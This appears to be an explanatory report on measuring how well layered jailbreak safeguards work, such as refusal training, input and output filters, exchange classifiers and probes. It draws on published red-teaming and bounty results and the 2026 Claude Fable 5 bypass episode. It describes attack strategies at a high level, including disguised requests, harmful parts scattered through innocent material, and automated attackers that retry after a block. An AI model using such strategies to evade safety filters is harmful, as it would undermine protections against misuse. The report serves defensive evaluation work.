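*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, offers a method for the last step. The researchers randomly sampled whole papers, with repeats allowed, to keep related comparisons together. They also drew new values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity, within the error of their human labels, and used them to correct the result. They did this 10,000 times to obtain a 95% interval. An evaluator of jailbreaks could sample whole requests or techniques instead. The method fails if no attack succeeded, because every new sample would also contain no successes. The evaluator should then report the upper limit on the success rate for the effective number of attempts.

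When there are too few human labels for a reliable correction, the evaluator can publish both the uncorrected and corrected rates. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, gives the uncorrected rate as its main result and the corrected one as a check.

Comparisons between configurations should also pair the results for each request. On Vicuna, the intervals for the unprotected model (69% to 79%) and the vote over altered copies (59% to 70%) overlap slightly. But in Alotaibi and Ahmed's request-by-request comparison, 43 attempts succeeded only without the vote and 15 only with it. If the vote made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about three times in 10,000.

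### The UK institute's principles

The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a broader process with five steps. A developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are good enough. The first step of the test plan is part of the institute's first step, and the test plan's other five steps are ways of gathering evidence.

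Unlike the test plan, the institute's process covers safeguards that control who can use the system and safeguards that keep the others effective over time. The institute also recommends that outside organisations gather or review the evidence. Regular reassessment matters because a narrow interval describes only the system and attacks at the time of the test, and someone may discover a new jailbreak the following week.

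The test plan always requires attacks on the assembled system, while the AI Security Institute accepts red-teaming of either all the safeguards combined or individual components. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing everything at once is often impractical, and suggests testing components separately and combining the results. The two approaches are closer than they sound, because in the detailed example by Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, the red team faces refusal training and both filters together, and the developer tests account bans separately. Testing the bans separately doesn't require any assumption about whether the filters and the model miss the same requests.

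One set of results may not cover every version of a product. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends separate reports for each major deployment, because a developer may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers. For example, if approved researchers can use a model without its input filter, the evaluator has to attack that version too.

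## What has been reported about the layers of deployed systems?

People outside an AI company can rarely test a commercial system's layers in full because they can't switch them on and off, so they depend on what the developer publishes. Anthropic has published results for several generations of its filters. These include figures for the model alone, the filters alone and the whole system, but the figures seldom come from the same jailbreak attempts.

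### Separate filters for requests and answers

Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic described in January 2025, are the input and output filters in several of the earlier examples. They are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the system should allow and block. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write harmful and harmless examples based on the rules, then trained the filters on them. If a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples.

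The team designed the two filters to support each other. They trained the input filter to block harmful requests, and also requests for answers disguised so that the output filter could not decipher them. Testing the input filter only on plainly harmful requests would not measure this second ability.

The test on a sample of bounty prompts, described earlier, comes close to what a layer-by-layer estimate needs. The success rate was 16% with no layers, 14% with model refusal, 2% after the team added the input filter, and 0.5% with all three layers. Model refusal therefore let through about 88% of the attempts that could succeed, the input filter 14% of those that remained, and the output filter 25% of the rest. These tests cover four of the eight possible combinations of layers. Removing the output filter from the full system would raise the success rate by 1.5 percentage points, but the effect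 of removing the input filter is unknown because the team did not report a test with only model refusal and the output filter.

The later test on chemical weapons was reported in less detail. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the whole system's jailbreak success rate at 4.4% with both filters added, compared with 86% with refusal training alone. The filters together therefore missed about 5.1% (4.4/86) of the attempts that got past the model, but the published figures don't show how much each filter contributed. The two filters together also required 23.7% more computing and caused the rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on real traffic.

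Sharma and colleagues plotted separate detection rates for each filter, and the output filter did better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. This may be due more to the test than to the filter, because the team chose disguises that were new to the input filter but did not necessarily produce new kinds of answers.

The human red-teaming tested the whole system. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and told them how the system was built. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The easiest of the ten questions was answered in more than 30 reports and the hardest in four, so the choice of questions strongly affected the success rate. The best submissions mostly exploited the grading scheme instead of defeating the filters. The team concluded that attackers tend to target a system's weakest component,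 which in this case was the grader.

The first paper reported no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic's summary a year later reports that a bug bounty found one. Further red-teaming of a system with separate input and output filters found four jailbreaks that got it to answer every target question in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Each took an average of 27 hours to find.

### One filter for the whole exchange

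In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei, Sharma and colleagues described two weaknesses in the older design. A harmful request can look innocent if its parts are scattered through other material, and so can a harmful answer if the output filter doesn't process the request. The two filters could therefore let a harmful exchange through even if each classified its own text reasonably.

These attacks often made the model's answers worse. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. This difference worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find other versions that harmed the answers less.

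Their solution was the exchange classifier, which reads the input and output together. It used 50% more computation than the separate filters, so the team added a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to it. In the final version, this first stage is a probe, which adds almost no computation because it reuses activations the model has already calculated.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic | Relative computing cost |
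|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Dividing the third column by the second gives discoveries per query, which is not an attack success rate because one discovery could give an attacker hundreds of harmful answers.

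The savings in computing are clear, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query as the separate filters. If both systems had been equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time. The corresponding figure for the final system, which had one vulnerability, is about 15%. The systems also guarded different models, and the team changed the questions and the bounty payments between some of the tests.

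Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but bounty testing has missed such jailbreaks before. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the earlier two-stage system that matched an unguarded model's level of detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Filters that share information

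The move to stages changes how miss rates combine. When an attempt has to get past two ordinary filters, the second can catch what the first misses. In the staged design, the second filter never receives the exchanges that the first fails to escalate. If the probe fails to escalate 2% of harmful exchanges, and the second stage passes 3% of those it receives, then

miss rate of the two stages = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.9%

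Multiplying 2% by 3% would give 0.06%, which is about 80 times too low. Together, these stages miss at least as much as the probe alone, however good the second stage is, so the earlier rule that a system misses no more than its strongest layer doesn't apply to them either.

The second stage doesn't give a verdict of its own, because the final score combines the results of both stages:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

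Suppose the system blocks any escalated exchange with a final score above zero. If the probe scores an exchange 3 and the classifier scores it −2, the final score is 0.75 and the system blocks it, although the classifier alone would have passed it. An evaluator can't attribute the block to just one of them by checking which blocked first.

Cunningham, Wei, Sharma and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with those of an external classifier than the scores of two external classifiers did with each other. The probe and the classifier also worked better together than either did alone. This fits Yang's finding that different kinds of checks overlap less. But the researchers measured the correlation between scores, not between misses, so their result can't be used in the formula for joint miss rates. They also used prompts collected in advance.

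For a layer-by-layer estimate, the simplest solution is to treat all the stages as one layer:

residual attack success rate = P(model complies) × P(filters pass the exchange, given that the model complied)

Measuring both shares again requires the model's answers to requests that the filters would have blocked immediately. The second share may change whenever the developer updates the model, because the probe reads that model's activations. The same approach would suit OpenAI's staged filters, which Cunningham, Wei, Sharma and colleagues describe as a fast topic classifier followed by a check that uses more compute.

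### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic used a staged design of this kind when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is for the public and has extra filters for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of trusted partners. When Fable 5's filters flag a request, most versions of the product send it to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it.

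A blocked request can therefore still get a harmful answer. For a single request, the success rate of the whole product is

P(Fable 5 gives a harmful answer) + P(request goes to Opus 4.8) × P(Opus 4.8 gives a harmful answer, given that it receives the request)

Anthropic argues that Fable 5 gives attackers no extra help with cyberattacks because it performs nearly the same as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. This claim is about added risk and can be true even if the second term is large.

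SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed soon after Fable 5's launch to have broken its safeguards, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

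Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could also produce the demonstration code. It therefore regarded the technique as a minor bypass that gave access only to routine defensive work.

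The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure is for one known technique and may not hold against an adaptive attack. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Fable 5 already had an unusually wide "safety margin", Anthropic's term for the probably harmless requests it blocks to reduce the risk of missing a harmful one.

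The episode affected other releases. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that in late June OpenAI gave only a small group of partners access to its new models, at the government's request and reportedly because of similar concerns.

An attack success rate would not have settled the argument over Fable 5, because people could agree that the technique worked every time and still disagree about whether its results were dangerous.

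### Grading what a jailbreak unlocks

After the redeployment, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It adds up scores for four things:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different targets or types of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
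- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been. Reviewers can raise the final level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it.

A success rate doesn't measure capability gain. Suppose one technique works on 90% of attempts but finds only flaws that any free scanner would find, while another works on 2% of attempts and produces attacks that would otherwise require a leading expert. The first technique's success rate is 45 times as high, but it would be rated CJS-0, and the second could be far more serious. The CJS scale doesn't measure how often a technique works, although needing many retries lowers the score for ease of weaponization.

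A jailbreak's severity can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

This is a sensible way to measure added risk, but it makes the result depend on other companies' products. If another company released an equally capable model with weak filters, a jailbreak of Fable 5 would be rated less severe, even though the public would be no safer. A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model also has an obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and is working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

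What counts as a successful jailbreak has also changed. Fable 5's filters blocked many requests to look for vulnerabilities, including some that Anthropic considered low-risk. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. An answer that counted as a jailbreak in June could therefore be allowed in September, and an evaluator comparing the two versions should grade both by the same standard.

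### What the system cards disclose

A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The Fable 5 card has one result for the cyber filters alone. They flagged 407 of 410 runs on a test of writing software exploits, a miss rate of 0.7% with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.1%. These were ordinary test runs with no attempt to disguise the task. The filters flagged them after 27 turns on average, and this result doesn't show how much useful work the model had done before a run was flagged.

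Results for the whole system depend heavily on the attacker. One outside tester tried 30 public jailbreaks and found Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-turn cyber requests. The UK's AI Security Institute, testing the same launch version of the safeguards, developed a jailbreak that worked on single-turn cyber requests within a few hours. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get the model through several steps of a longer attack, but not reliably through a whole one. The institute had to adapt its methods to the new setting, so it cautions that these times don't measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models.

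Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could make up to 400 calls to the model and go back to an earlier point whenever the filters blocked it. The attacker completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, each with its usual safeguards. Anthropic chose tasks that models of this level could usually complete, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain the 5%. But the models differ as well as their filters. Running the attacker on Mythos 5 with no cyber filters would have isolated the filters' contribution.

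In another comparison in the card, both systems do use the same model. On plainly worded harmful requests in 16 policy areas, Mythos 5 gave harmful answers 2.9% of the time without deployment safeguards, and Fable 5 did so 3.1% of the time with its filters on. The new filters cover only a few subjects and the test averages over many others, so the similar rates don't show that the filters do nothing.

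Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on this test with the production filters off, so the results measure model refusal. The model gave harmful answers to 5.3% of the requests with no system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and to 0.5% with the system prompt used on Anthropic's consumer site. The operator's instructions can therefore cut the share of harmful answers more than tenfold without retraining the model.

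The cyber filters were tested separately and, according to the card, "fully saturate" the measure, meaning that they flagged essentially all the harmful examples. This test and the one that produced the 5.3% used different requests, so multiplying the filters' miss rate by the 5.3% would give a meaningless residual success rate of about zero.

Two outside tests of the whole Fable 5.1 system show why the definition of success matters. Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker that got useful information from none of 100 harmful requests and from two of 100 requests that could have had either a harmful or a legitimate purpose. Even if the 100 harmful requests were a fair sample, the 95% upper limit on this attacker's success rate for such requests would be about 3%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, spent 74 hours trying to produce working exploits. It never succeeded with Fable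 5.1 alone, but it did in four sessions where a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Whether those four count as successes depends on whether the evaluator is testing Fable 5.1 or everything an attacker could do with it.

The table summarises the results that are most useful for separating the layers:

| System and result | Attempts tested | What it measures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
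| Constitutional Classifiers: 16%, 14%, 2% and 0.5% success | Prompts from the bounty programme | Layers added one at a time | The other four configurations |
| Constitutional Classifiers: 86% and 4.4% success | Prepared chemical-weapons attacks | Refusal alone, then all layers | A split between the two filters |
| Constitutional Classifiers++: 1 vulnerability in 198,000 queries | Human attackers who adapted | Whole system | Success rate per attempt, and which layer stopped each one |
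| Fable 5: 407 of 410 runs flagged | Undisguised cyber tasks | Cyber filters | The same test with jailbreaks |
| Fable 5: 5% of tasks completed | Automated attacker that adapted | Whole system | The same attacks on Mythos 5 without filters |
| Fable 5.1: 5.3% or 0.5% harmful answers | Plain requests in 16 policy areas | Model refusal | The filters' verdicts on these requests |
| Fable 5.1: nearly all examples flagged | Harmful cyber examples | Cyber filters | The model's answers to these examples |
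| Fable 5.1: 0 of 100 harmful requests answered | Gray Swan's automated attacker | Whole system | Which layer stopped each attempt |

Only the first row, from a January 2025 paper, gives results for the same prompts as the developer adds each layer. Newer cards contain many more tests, but a reader can't combine them into a layer-by-layer estimate.

Subtracting results in one card from those in another doesn't work either. Fable 5's rate of harmful answers to plain requests on the consumer site is 1.5% in the June card but 0.5% in the September card. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of its tests.

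The filters change between cards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model launched with almost all biology requests blocked. An update in August cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful requests, but the announcement doesn't give the filter's miss rate before or after the change.

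The June card reported that Fable 5 declined 0.01% of harmless requests without a system prompt. The test probably did not count a switch to the weaker model as a refusal if that model answered. An operator measuring how often the filters interfere with harmless requests would need to count these switches separately.

### Should developers publish results for each layer?

Developers have a good reason to withhold some results. A table of miss rates for each technique would show attackers where to start and save them much of the work of finding a jailbreak. Even an average miss rate for each layer could help an attacker decide which layer to target. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their filters for security reasons.

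The argument is weaker for averages than for results on particular techniques. Attackers can already learn a good deal from the product. Anthropic notifies users when a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, so users can usually tell whether a filter blocked the request or the model refused it. Participants in the first bounty programme knew how the system was built, but none of them reported a universal jailbreak.

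When a developer withholds all results for individual layers, it is hard for anyone else to check how much the system depends on a single layer. Suppose two systems each let through 0.5% of attempts. In one, the model and the filters each stop most attacks. In the other, the model complies with nearly everything, and the filters stop almost all the attacks that fail. If someone finds a way past the filters, the second system has little left to stop an attack, but readers can't tell this from the published rate.

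Sharing the details privately with outside evaluators avoids much of the security problem. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic promised US government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and said it would share new safeguards for independent testing. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the filters from before and after the redeployment and found both "extraordinarily strong". It doesn't give the success rates behind that judgement, so readers can't check it.

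Researchers without such access can still examine what companies publish. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research centre Simula compared the card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable the cards were. Simula did not set out to test the models.

Developers could reasonably give trusted evaluators the results for each technique and configuration, and publish only the averages for each layer, along with the number of attempts, the type of attack and the test date. They could release more detail once they have fixed a weakness and checked that other companies' systems don't share it, since filters trained on similar data may fail on the same requests.
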